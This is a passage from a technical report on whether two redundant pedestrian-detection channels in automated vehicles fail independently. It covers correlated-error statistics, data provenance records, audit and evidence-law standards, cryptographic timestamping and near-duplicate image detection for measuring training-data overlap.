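The approximation from Gottschalk and colleagues assumed that both channels fail equally often. For channels that fail with different probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the full formula is

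*P*(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If both rates are 0.001 and *ρ* is 0.1, the first term is 0.000001 and the second is about 0.0001, so joint failures are about 100 times as frequent as they would be under independence. When A misses a pedestrian, B misses the same one about one time in ten, rather than one time in a thousand.

A correlation can look modest when the channels have different failure rates. If A fails once in 1,000 scenes and B once in 100, *ρ* cannot exceed about 0.31. At that value B fails every time A does, so it provides no backup for A. An assessor should therefore look at the joint failure rate as well as the correlation.

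Suppose the safety case allows both channels to miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters. If each channel fails once in 1,000, the formula permits a correlation of at most 0.009. To find out how shared frames affect that correlation, the developer could train small trial versions of both channels, first with no shared frames and then with 1, 5 and 20 per cent shared, and count the joint misses each time. The threshold would be the largest overlap that keeps joint misses within the allowance, minus a margin for the differences between the trial networks and the real ones. If the trial pair exceeds the allowance even with no shared frames, the developer cannot support the claim by limiting overlap.

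The unit of the threshold matters as much as the number. Suppose only 2,000 of the vendor's frames, or 1 per cent, also appear in channel A's data, but those frames contain half of channel B's examples of half-hidden pedestrians. This overlap would fall within a limit of 2 per cent of frames but exceed a limit on shared examples of half-hidden pedestrians.

Percentages are a poor measure of shared starting weights, auto-labelling models or labelling instructions. A simple rule is to treat any sharing of these as material unless the developer has explained beforehand why it could not matter.

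The developer should set these limits before anyone looks at the results. If an engineer finds 3 per cent overlap and no limit exists, the developer can easily argue that 5 per cent would have been reasonable. The developer can prevent this by giving the independent reviewer a dated document with the limit for each claim, the unit, the search settings and the consequence of exceeding the limit. The limit applies to the true amount of sharing, and a search finds only part of it. If the limit is 1,000 frames and the search has a recall of 80 per cent, 800 matches indicate about 1,000 shared frames, which reaches the limit. The developer may later have a good reason to change a limit, but the assessor should then see both versions and know which results the developer had seen before the change.

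### Separate data, shared errors

Even if the developer proves all seven claims, the channels may still fail together because some scenes are hard for almost any detector. Conventional software has a similar problem. In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a version of the same missile-defence program without communicating. On a million random tests, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

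Eckhardt and Lee had already given a mathematical reason to expect this. Let *θ* be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. If *θ* varies between inputs, two separately written programs fail together with probability

E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

Here E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term is the product of the average failure rates. The second term is positive unless every input is equally difficult.

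For example, suppose 1 per cent of street scenes are hard, and each channel fails on one in ten of those and never on the others. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 scenes. Both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0001, which is 100 times the product of their individual failure rates. The earlier example with *ρ* at 0.1 gave the same joint failure rate, but here the channels need not have shared any data.

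*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents built on several companies' models. The 48 programs that passed an initial screening produced 429 cases of joint failure in a million tests, against 115 expected under independence. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the joint failures came from ambiguous or especially hard parts of the specification. Labelling guidelines can similarly cause joint failures in learned channels, since an unclear rule about half-hidden pedestrians can mislead two separate teams in the same way.

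Neural networks behave similarly. In the experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, errors on handwritten letters stayed correlated at 0.58 even with separate data. They ran every combination of same or different data, architecture and starting weights ten times, and statistical tests rejected independence in all of them. However, the separate data were two halves of one dataset, with the same source and labelling conventions, so the experiment removed shared files but left most other shared causes in place. Errors might be less correlated between two channels with entirely separate histories.

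Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to remove the correlation during training by penalising one network for giving the other's wrong answer. With a very strong penalty, the correlation fell below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from 91 to about 72 per cent. A mild penalty raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, but the correlation was still around 0.5.

Different views of the same object helped more. In another experiment, five networks each saw handwritten digits from a different angle, and the average correlation was 0.24. All five still misread the same digits about 3 per cent of the time, whereas their individual accuracies imply about 0.1 per cent if their errors were independent.

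Real sensors show a similar pattern. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a separate detector using LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes. The table lists each detector's miss rate, derived from their results, and the product of the two, which is how often both would miss the same object if their misses were independent.

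| Distance | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

The overall figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.40, and those within 10 metres to about 0.16. Distance therefore explains part of the dependence, because both detectors perform worse on distant objects, but joint misses exceed the product of the separate miss rates in every distance band. The high miss rates include distant objects and boxes in the wrong position, so they do not predict how often a car would fail to brake. Both detectors were also probably trained on the same nuScenes scenes, in which case the study cannot separate the effects of shared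 data and difficulty. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that different sensor principles can often reduce the influence of common factors but not eliminate it.

The evidence on architecture is mixed. Gottschalk and colleagues found changing it made almost no difference, but they only added one layer to a small network. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared whole families of detectors in a driving simulator. Two closely related detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, made errors on the same 15.6 per cent of objects, while a pair from different families, FCOS and SSD, shared errors on 7.1 per cent. Each pair's average error rate was about 20 per cent, so independent errors would have coincided on roughly 4 per cent of objects. Five different detectors still shared errors on 4.4 per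 cent.

Shared data does not always produce strongly correlated errors either. Li and colleagues trained several types of model on the same small set of photographs. Two convolutional networks, the usual type for images, made errors that were highly correlated with each other's but only weakly correlated with those of the other types. Data provenance is therefore an imperfect guide to how likely models are to fail together, whether their data is shared or separate.

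Studies of language models also give little reason to treat different developers as evidence of independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer at about twice the baseline rate or more. This agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If accuracy has the same effect on road detectors, improving both channels could make their remaining failures more alike.

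The effect of a common developer is less certain. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on numerical estimates and could not distinguish same-family pairs from other pairs. Errors in single estimates from different models were correlated at 0.59, so 30 of these estimates were worth fewer than two independent ones. Because language models learn from overlapping public text, these results are a weak guide to two detectors with documented, separate training data.

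### Testing for correlated errors directly

The developer can also run both channels on the same labelled scenes and count how often A fails, B fails and both fail. These counts cover every cause of failure in those scenes, including the difficulty of the scenes and causes outside the training data. Even perfect data provenance would not reveal, for example, the calibration fault described in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which misplaces objects while each sensor still appears healthy.

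Several statistics can summarise the count. Error consistency, which *LAION-C* (2025) uses to compare image classifiers with people, is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. It is 0 at chance level and equals *ρ* when both channels fail equally often. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) calculates what fraction of the reliability gain expected under independence is achieved by redundancy. For two equally reliable channels, either of which can trigger braking, this fraction is 1 − *ρ*. The joint failure rate itself is harder to misread than these statistics. With *ρ* at 0.1, the developer could report 90 per cent of the expected gain even though joint failures may be 100 times as frequent as the product of the two channels' failure rates.

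*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* proposes a less direct test for its freight train. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are associated. If they are, the engineers retrain the neural network on different data or change its structure. If the test finds no association, the analysis treats the channels' missed obstacles as independent and multiplies their probabilities. The paper reports no results from this procedure.

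The pixels that two channels rely on are weak evidence of whether the channels fail independently. One channel might rely on a pedestrian's head and the other on the legs, yet both could fail in the dark. Two good channels might also rely on the same pixels because that is where the obstacle is, and so fail the test even if their rare mistakes are unrelated. A test on too few images may find no association when one exists.

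The analysis assumes that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles, so a pair misses 0.16 per cent, and three independent pairs give a hazard rate of about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, below the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷. If the correlation within each pair were 0.58, as in the experiment with letters, a pair would miss about 2.4 per cent, and the hazard rate would rise to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, eleven times the tolerable rate. The value for letters may not apply to trains, but the calculation shows why the engineers need to measure the correlation.

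Counting joint failures directly can refute independence with a moderate amount of data. If each channel has a failure rate of 0.001, channel A would fail in about 100 of 100,000 independent scenes. Channel B would probably fail in none of those 100 if the channels were independent, but in about ten if *ρ* were 0.1.

Confirming independence takes far more data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the joint failure rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million independent scenes with no joint failures. Neighbouring frames from one drive do not count as independent scenes. Testing on selected hard scenes produces more failures, but to convert the result into a failure rate for the road, the developer must know how common such scenes are there.

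A developer who cannot show independence can include the dependence in the calculation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) contrasts the binomial model, which assumes independent sensor errors, with the beta-binomial, which allows for dependence. The failure probability varies in the beta-binomial, much as *θ* does in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The developer still needs data to estimate how much it varies, and the rare, difficult scenes that matter most provide few observations.

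The labels on the test scenes need checking too. If annotators leave half-hidden pedestrians out of both the training labels and the test labels, both channels can miss one of them without the test counting an error. In Hawkins's example, people outside the development team create the verification data, which helps only if they don't repeat the original labelling mistakes.

Wrong test labels can also exaggerate the correlation, because two channels that both give the right answer are then counted as failing together. This may have happened in the experiment with letters, where the correlation was close to 1 on the images that were easiest for the networks. The study of numerical estimates checked for this problem and flagged 5.5 per cent of its answers as possible errors, but removing them changed the average error by only about 5 per cent. For two road channels, joint failures should be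 rare enough for engineers to inspect each one by hand.

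## Judging records kept at collection time

A developer who cannot run millions of test scenes will rely on records of where the data came from. Collection records survive for all of channel A's frames and most of channel B's. The assessor has to check that these records contain the facts needed to support the independence claim, and that they describe the data actually used to train the two networks.

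### What a useful record contains

Many people and systems handle a frame between the camera and the training run, and each can introduce something that the two channels share. An entry that the car's computer makes on the day of the drive cannot show what a labelling vendor did six months later, so a useful record gains new entries at each stage of handling.

| Entry | What it should hold | What it can reveal about the two channels |
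|---|---|---|
| Capture device | Car, camera serial number, firmware version | A camera fault common to both datasets |
| Time and route | Start and end times with time zone, satellite positions | Drives or places that appear in both |
| File hashes | A hash of each file as the camera wrote it | Identical files, and any later change to a file |
| Custody transfers | Sender, recipient, date and resale rights | A supplier that also served the other channel |
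| Labelling | Vendor, subcontractor, team, guideline version, auto-labelling model | Common annotators, rules or draft labels |
| Filtering | Program version, settings and a list of discarded frames | A selection rule that removed the same scenes from both |
| Training manifest | Hashes of every image and label file a run read, and of its starting weights | What each network actually learned from |

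Filtering is easy to overlook. Abbaspour and colleagues describe pipelines in which vision-language models, which process both images and text, choose which recordings to keep. If both channels' developers use the same model and it rarely selects half-hidden pedestrians, both training sets will be short of them, even if the sets share no images, streets or annotators. This gap would be visible only in the list of discarded frames.

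Developers need a training manifest for every run because datasets keep changing. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a loop in which engineers flag a working model's mistakes, send those images back for relabelling, then retrain and redeploy the model. A general description of "the channel B dataset" therefore does not identify the data used to train a particular version of channel B. Developers also compress camera and LiDAR files to save storage, which changes the hashes. Unless the record links each compressed file's hash to the original's, nobody can match the training set to the collection log.

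### Why the time of recording matters

An annotation supervisor who records the team and the guideline version on the day of labelling can read both off the screen. Two years later, the guidelines may have changed several times and half the team may have left. A supervisor who writes the record at that point has to reconstruct both details, perhaps knowing which answer would support the safety case.

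Some facts are lost by the time provenance is reconstructed. A supervisor may have told labelers, without writing it down, whether to label a pedestrian seen only through a car's windows. A vendor may have deleted its raw video or removed GPS positions to protect privacy.

The likelihood ratio shows how much this can matter. Suppose the evidence is a statement that different teams labelled the two channels' frames, and the assessor starts with a 20 per cent probability that one team did both. The other figures are also invented:

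| Source of the statement | Probability of the statement if one team did both | Probability if the teams were different | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a shared team afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log written on the day | 2% | 95% | 0.02 | About 0.5% |
| Manager's recollection two years later | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | About 5% |

A record's early date rules out only motives that arose later. A vendor that has promised exclusive footage has a reason to write "not supplied to other customers" on the day of delivery. The assessor should therefore ask both when the record was written and what the writer stood to gain at the time.

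### The business records rule in US evidence law

US courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made out of court and offered to prove that its contents are true. A company's log is hearsay, but Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) makes an exception for business records. The legal treatise chapter *§ 33.10 Business Records* sets out the conditions. The information must come from someone with firsthand knowledge, and the record must date from at or near the time of the event. The business must have regularly made and kept such records, and a custodian or other qualified witness normally has to confirm that these conditions are met.

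The treatise quotes the reasons the rule's drafters gave for trusting such records, including systematic checking, the "habits of precision" that come from regular work, and the business's own reliance on the records. The test driver's log fits this description well because engineers need it to find their own footage, but a supplier's declaration written once for the safety case does not.

Routine record-keeping does not make a record reliable if the writer expects a dispute. The record at issue in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) was a railway's accident report. According to Harvard Wiki's *Accident Reports*, a set of course notes, a lower court had described such reports as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". The notes give the example of a bus driver who fills in the company's standard accident form three hours after a crash and blames the other driver. The form is routine and prompt,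 but the driver already has a reason to lie. A provenance form that a vendor completes to win a contract has the same weakness.

In a safety case, the developer has the burden of proving that the evidence deserves trust, whereas under the business records rule, once a record meets the other conditions, the opposing party has to show that it is untrustworthy. The rule also governs only whether the court may consider the record, and a jury may still disbelieve it.

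### Contemporaneous recording in medicines regulation

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) inspects British drug laboratories, trials and factories. Under MHRA's *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), data should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). For laboratory studies, a 2021 OECD document takes precedence, according to MHRA's *Guidance on GxP data integrity* (2018).

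Much of the guidance is about making it hard to add entries late or alter them. Laboratories should have synchronised clocks where the work happens, and should keep official records within reach so that nobody writes a result on scrap paper and copies it out later. They should number blank forms and account for each one, which stops people from recreating a page unnoticed. Computer systems should keep an audit trail showing who changed what, when and why, without overwriting the original entry, and ordinary users should not be able to switch it off.

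A developer can adopt nearly all of this for driving data. Two further provisions apply directly to the training set. Laboratories should keep the data they exclude, with the justification, so that a reviewer can check the decision. They should also keep every attempt visible when someone processes the same data repeatedly with adjusted settings. Under these rules, an engineer who adjusted a filter until it removed an inconvenient batch would leave a record of each attempt and of the excluded data.

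The MHRA also warns that integrity controls do not guarantee data quality. A log can accurately show that annotators followed guideline 2.1 even if that guideline told them to skip half-hidden pedestrians.

### What auditors treat as reliable evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US public companies. PCAOB's *AS 1105* treats evidence as generally more reliable when:

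- it comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company;
- the auditor obtains it directly;
- it consists of original documents;
- the company has effective controls over the information it produces.

Guidance in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *1051 Sufficient appropriate audit evidence* rates a written record made at the time of a meeting above a later oral account of it. It also says that all such generalisations have important exceptions, for instance where an independent source knows little about the matter.

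The vendor's 200,000 frames resemble electronic information that a company receives from someone else and gives to its auditor. Under PCAOB requirements for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the auditor must find out where such information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it. The auditor must also test whether the company modified the information, or test the controls that would prevent modification. Earlier PCAOB standards did not specify these duties, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024). The duties do not include establishing that the outside source was right, which an assessor of training data would still have to consider.

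The most useful idea from auditing is the direction of testing, meaning that the errors an auditor can find depend on which records the auditor starts from. According to the Canadian guidance, an auditor who checks recorded debts can find overstated ones but not unrecorded ones. To find those, the auditor has to start elsewhere, for example with unpaid invoices. Similarly, tracing frames from a training manifest back to the vehicle logs shows that the listed frames have a real origin, but it cannot reveal frames that the network learned from and the manifest leaves out.

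### How hashes, signatures and timestamps work

Cryptography can fix a record in place without anyone having to trust the developer's clock or filing system. The developer would proceed as follows:

1. A program computes a hash of each image file, for example with the function SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number.
2. The program writes the hashes into a manifest, together with the car, date and route, and then hashes the manifest itself. This single number now depends on every image and every entry.
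3. The person responsible signs a statement containing that number. The signing program uses a private key, which only the signer should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result.
4. The developer sends the number to an outside timestamping authority. The authority adds the time from its own clock, signs the two together and returns the result as a token. It never sees the images.

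An assessor can check the record later by hashing the images and the manifest again, comparing the results with the stored hashes, and verifying both signatures. The probability that any two of *n* different files share a SHA-256 hash by chance is about *n*²/2²⁵⁷, or roughly 10⁻⁶⁵ for all 1.8 million frames, so accidental matches are not a concern. The older functions MD5 and SHA-1 are unsuitable because an attacker can construct two different files with the same hash.

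A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved the statement. If five employees share one login and one key, the signature does not show which of them approved it. This is one reason the MHRA objects to shared accounts.

The timestamp proves that the manifest existed in exactly this form by the stated time, but not when it was written. A developer who obtains a token in 2026 for a log dated 2024 has shown only that the log existed in 2026. If the log entry included an unpredictable number published that morning, such as a lottery result, this would show that the entry was not written earlier, though the photographs could still be old.

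Signatures and timestamps, like bare hashes, do not guarantee that a manifest's contents are true or complete. A dishonest developer could also timestamp two manifests and later produce the more convenient one. Including the previous day's hash in each new manifest makes this harder, because removing or replacing one day's manifest breaks the link to every later one. The developer would then have to maintain two complete chains from the start, and sending the daily hashes to the independent reviewer prevents that too.

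### How records fail, and how to test them

Suppliers copy declarations. When asked whether it has sold the footage to anyone else, a vendor may paste in last year's answer, and the developer may then paste that into a database, where it looks like a second source. Under AS 1105, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. The assessor can choose 50 frames and ask the vendor for the original drive logs and purchase contracts behind them. Writing directly to a subcontractor is better still. Identical wording or the same spelling mistake in declarations from supposedly unrelated suppliers suggests at least a common template.

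An assessor can find gaps in a log by comparing it with something the log's keeper did not write. If a car's odometer rose by 9,400 kilometres in three months and the logged drives add up to 7,900, then 1,500 kilometres are missing from the log. They may be trips to the garage, or drives whose footage went into a dataset without a log entry. If recordings are numbered consecutively and the log jumps from 311 to 318, the assessor can also ask about the six recordings in between.

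Backfilling means writing entries long after the event and dating them as though they were made on the day. The database's creation times may reveal it, for example if 180 days of entries were created in one afternoon. Anachronisms are another sign, such as an entry dated March 2024 that cites a labelling guideline issued in June 2025. A late entry can still be correct, and people sometimes have good reasons for making one. If the writer marks it as late, the assessor can treat it as reconstructed provenance. Concealing the delay casts doubt on the writer's other entries.

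To test whether the logged origin is real, the assessor can draw frames at random from the manifest and trace each one to the vehicle's log, the camera's serial number and the driver's timesheet. If a fraction *f* of the frames has a false or missing origin, a sample of *n* frames misses all of them with probability

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* is 1 per cent, a sample of 299 frames brings this below 5 per cent. But 1 per cent of channel B's 600,000 documented frames is 6,000, and those frames could include most of the channel's half-hidden pedestrians. A separate sample from the frames that show such pedestrians would guard against this.

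Manifests may also differ from what the network was trained on. Recomputing the hashes of 800,000 frames at 2 megabytes each means reading 1.6 terabytes, which takes only a little over two hours at 200 megabytes a second. Matching hashes show that the stored files are the listed files, but the training program may have read others as well. The training log can help check this. If the network processes 64 frames per step, one pass through 800,000 frames takes 12,500 steps. A log with 14,000 steps per pass implies 896,000 frames, or 96,000 more than the manifest lists. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as showing the network rare scenes more than once, and the settings file should confirm it.

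A stronger test is to replay part of the training. The assessor takes a saved copy of the network from the middle of the run, trains it on the next few hundred steps of data in the recorded order, and compares the result with the next saved copy. Small numerical differences between processors are normal, so the parties need to agree beforehand on how close the two copies must be.

The omission of pretrained weights is the easiest failure to miss, because a manifest of images can be perfect without listing them. The assessor should ask for the hash of the weights at step zero. If the developer says the network started from random values, rerunning the same program with the same random seed should reproduce them. The first entry in the training log gives a cruder check. An untrained classifier with *k* equally weighted categories typically starts with an error score (cross-entropy loss) near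 ln *k*, or about 3.7 for 40 types of traffic sign. A run that starts at 0.4 did not begin from random weights. A start near 3.7 is inconclusive, because developers often attach a new, random final layer to a pretrained network, and that combination also starts near 3.7.

### What practitioners report about traceability

There is little evidence about how carmakers handle such records. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers from two teams at one carmaker. One team worked on perception inside the cabin, such as driver monitoring, and the other on perception of the road. Two interviewees designed systems, six prepared data or built and tested models, and two verified the finished functions. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and two researchers coded the transcripts together.

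The study concerned leakage between training and evaluation data, so it does not measure sharing between redundant channels. All six people who worked on data and models had encountered leakage, some of them only in academic or personal projects. The designers and verification engineers recalled no specific case. The usual cause was a careless split of the data. One engineer had pooled images from several vehicles and divided them at random, 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for validation. Another described footage of the same place, recorded while driving in opposite directions, where an image comparison can easily miss the overlap. Those who had encountered leakage in industry said their teams caught it in feasibility or pilot work, well before production.

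Engineers in the study found leakage in two main ways. Some became suspicious when a model performed too well, but more compared images for similarity or grouped recordings by location, for example with satellite positions. Looking for unusually good performance would not reveal that two channels share training data, since neither channel's test score would necessarily look unusual. Comparing the data could reveal it, but only if someone compared the two channels' datasets with each other, and the engineers in the study compared parts of one dataset.

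Prevention depended more on experience than on formal policy. Several engineers wanted a preserved evaluation set and an automatic similarity check whenever new data arrived, and one recommended version control for datasets. Babu and colleagues list better traceability and dataset versioning among the improvements still needed. They also found that teams sometimes had different expectations about data provenance, even where each followed its own established practice. In the invented case, channel A's engineers and the purchasing department might each assume that the other had checked the vendor's other customers.

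Interviews with ten people at one company cannot show how common any of this is, and interviewees may describe their habits favourably. Three of the five researchers work at Volvo Cars, so they have access and knowledge but are also somewhat close to the subject. Still, an assessor has little reason to assume that a carmaker with mature safety processes also keeps complete data records.

### Audits of dataset documentation

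In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where AI training data comes from, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites it found licence omission rates above 70 per cent and error rates above 50 per cent. A licence is one of the simpler facts to record, but the record often went wrong when someone uploaded or repackaged another person's data.

The group's 2024 audit covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than 33 per cent had restrictive licences, yet over 80 per cent of the source content in widely used datasets carried restrictions on commercial use. The restrictions had been lost from the documentation somewhere between the source and the dataset. A custody record can omit any mention of a vendor's other customers in the same way, if each company passes on only what it thinks the next one needs.

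Completeness also seems to depend on whether anyone uses the dataset. Yang, Liang and Zou analysed 7,433 dataset descriptions on the hosting site Hugging Face in 2024. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 per cent had every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9 per cent of those with no downloads. A filled-in section may still be wrong.

These percentages do not apply to a carmaker's private logs. Volunteers wrote many of the public descriptions, whereas a vehicle computer writes much of a collection log. The vendor's declarations are more like the public descriptions, since people type them and copy them from one company to the next.

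### How far to prefer records

The best reason to prefer records is that only they can reliably supply certain facts, such as who employed the annotators. A collection log also covers every frame it lists, while a search for overlap finds only a fraction of the overlap that exists. A false log is hard to keep consistent with odometers, timesheets and a timestamping authority that its author does not control.

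Each record kept at collection time describes only one dataset. The suppliers for channels A and B could both keep honest logs and still have bought data from the same fleet operator, trading under different names. Neither would record an overlap it didn't know about, so the absence of such an entry is weak evidence that the channels are separate. Whoever keeps the log also chooses what goes into it, and neat paperwork costs much less than separate data collection.

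The objection is a good reason not to trust records by default, but it is weaker for some entries than for others. An assessor can give substantial weight to an entry that has been confirmed by something outside the record keeper's control, but should treat an untested entry as a statement by an interested party. For channel B's 600,000 documented frames, the records could be good evidence about cars, routes and files, which odometers and hashes can confirm, but much weaker evidence about who drew the boxes.

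## Estimating overlap when both datasets survive

Nobody can produce a log for the vendor's 200,000 frames, but the images survive, and so do channel A's million training frames. An engineer can compare every vendor frame with every channel A frame, which makes 200 billion pairs. The method has to recognise a shared frame even after someone has cropped or recompressed it, without producing so many false matches that the real ones are hard to find. Engineers can start by looking for identical files and then move on to looser kinds of similarity, which finds more shared frames but requires more checking.

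Most published evidence concerns leakage between a training set and a test set. The same search works with Channel B's training set in place of the test set, so these studies are a good guide to what each method catches. Their performance figures are less informative, because none of them measured joint failures.

### Identical files

The engineer stores the SHA-256 hash of each channel A file in a table, then looks up the hash of each vendor file. The lookup needs no threshold, and a false match is practically impossible unless two cameras produced the same trivial file, such as a completely black frame.

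Comparing file hashes misses any file that someone has saved again, since even a new date in the metadata changes the hash. Hashing the decoded pixels avoids this problem. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) did this for 3,064 brain scans, leaving out patient identifiers and labels, and found no identical images. However, recompression slightly changes the pixel values, so the pixel hashes no longer match. A vendor that resells video may well have recompressed it, so finding no matches rules out little more than direct copying.

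### Altered copies

A perceptual hash is a visual fingerprint that changes little when the image changes little. Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou (2023), in *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets*, describe a common version, often called pHash:

1. Shrink the image.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine.
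3. Keep the 64 values for the coarsest patterns.
4. Write a 1 for each value above their average and a 0 for each of the others.

The Hamming distance between two images is the number of bits in which their codes differ. The engineer has to choose the largest distance that counts as a match. Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou accepted only a distance of 0, while *Pixelis* (2026), which describes a model trained on images and video, flags pairs with a distance of up to 8.

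A looser threshold produces more false matches, and their number grows with the number of pairs compared. If unrelated images had random 64-bit codes, about one pair in 100 million would fall within 10 bits of each other, or about 2,000 false matches among 200 billion pairs. Real images are far from random, however. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image collection, shows unrelated pictures whose codes differ by only one bit, such as a bee, a bird and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background. Images of empty motorways at night might have similar codes for the same reason.

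Mirroring, heavy cropping and colour shifts cause misses. An engineer who expects mirrored or rotated copies can hash those versions of each image too, as Adimoolam and colleagues did. They audited the AICrowd Mapping Challenge, a set of satellite images with building outlines, and compared its official splits at distance 0:

| Images looked up | Where they looked | Images with a match |
|---|---|---|
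| 60,317 validation images | Training split | 56,368 (93.45%) |
| 60,697 test images | Training split | 56,608 (93.26%) |
| 280,741 training images | Validation split | 95,241 (33.92%) |

The first and third rows describe the same overlap, but the percentages differ greatly because the splits differ in size. A developer who reports overlap between two channels should therefore give it as a share of each channel's data. The training split was also highly repetitive, and only 15,392 training images remained after the researchers removed repeated, rotated and mirrored copies and the overlap with the validation split.

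They also checked two other datasets and found almost no matches. In one, the INRIA set of aerial images, 7 of 72,000 test patches matched a training patch. The examples they inspected were low-contrast views of water or grassland from different places, so someone has to inspect matches before counting them as overlap.

Road images add the problem of neighbouring frames. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024) measured their effect in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*. They used Cirrus, a Volvo dataset of 6,285 images in seven sequences from different places, with five sequences for training and two for testing. Only 47 pairs of training and test images were within 10 bits of each other, so the original split had almost no overlap.

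They then copied a random tenth of the 1,790 test images into the training set, removed the same number of other images and retrained the detector. They repeated this with ten random selections, then did the same for two tenths, and so on. Mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 1, rose from 0.486 without leakage to 0.595 at 10 per cent and 0.835 at 100 per cent. The first 179 images made up about 4 per cent of the training set but produced nearly a third of the total gain, probably because a random tenth of a sequence already shows most of its scenes. If so, datasets that share a small percentage of frames can share a large percentage of scenes.

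On KITTI the same comparison gave more than 27,000 close pairs, 851 of them at distance 0. Babu and colleagues had split the labelled images themselves, using the first 5,231 for training and the other 2,250 for testing, so the result applies to their split and not to KITTI's official test set. They acknowledge that a threshold of 10 may not capture every degree of similarity.

### Similar scenes

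An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, so that images with similar content get similar lists. The engineer computes an embedding for every frame and builds an index that returns channel A's closest frames for each vendor frame. A cosine similarity near 1 means two lists are almost proportional. Some of the engineers Babu and colleagues interviewed suggested this method, using CLIP, a widely used network trained on images and captions.

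The threshold matters as much here as it does for hashes. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) altered 5,000 photographs from a set of 31,783 by cropping, rotating, blurring, recolouring and similar changes, then used CLIP to search for the originals. At a threshold of 0.98, the search matched every unaltered copy but only 8 per cent of the altered ones, which rose to 16 per cent at 0.95.

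They chose strict thresholds so that almost every reported match would be real. This is cautious for researchers who want to show that overlap exists, but it favours a developer who wants to show that it doesn't, because strict thresholds can miss real matches. The method's area under the ROC curve was 0.98 out of 1, but that score averages over all thresholds, so an assessor should ask for the recall at the threshold the developer actually used.

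Lowering the threshold would find more altered copies, but false matches limit how far the engineer can lower it. Even at 0.95, up to about two in 10 million unrelated pairs matched. At that rate, 200 billion pairs would produce about 42,000 false matches.

Networks trained to recognise copies do better than general-purpose ones. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested 21 image methods on collections of up to 98,985 images. At a threshold that allowed one false match in 10 million pairs, the best copy detectors found 75.5 per cent of altered images, while DINOv2, a general-purpose network, found 65.0 per cent. The best detectors were trained on data licensed only for non-commercial use, which could rule them out for a carmaker. Most false matches came from near-identical images in a product catalogue, and a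 fleet that drives the same kind of road every day might also produce near-identical images.

Some engineers add a second check, using software to find distinctive points in both images and test whether they line up. The evidence for this is mixed. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that it did not improve detection at a comparable rate of false matches. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of scanned documents, used point matching because two scans of the same page often differ too much for perceptual hashes to match. Images of the same junction from two cameras are more like two scans of a page than two copies of a file, so the check may be worth trying on repeated routes.

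The index can also miss matches. Ramos and colleagues found that a single index over LAION, a collection of about 407 million web images, retrieved poorly, so they built a separate index for every million images. They then found 10.67 per cent of OpenImages test images and 4.64 per cent of ImageNet test images in LAION. This comparison resembles the two-channel problem because different people assembled the datasets. The true overlap could be considerably higher, given the low recall for altered copies.

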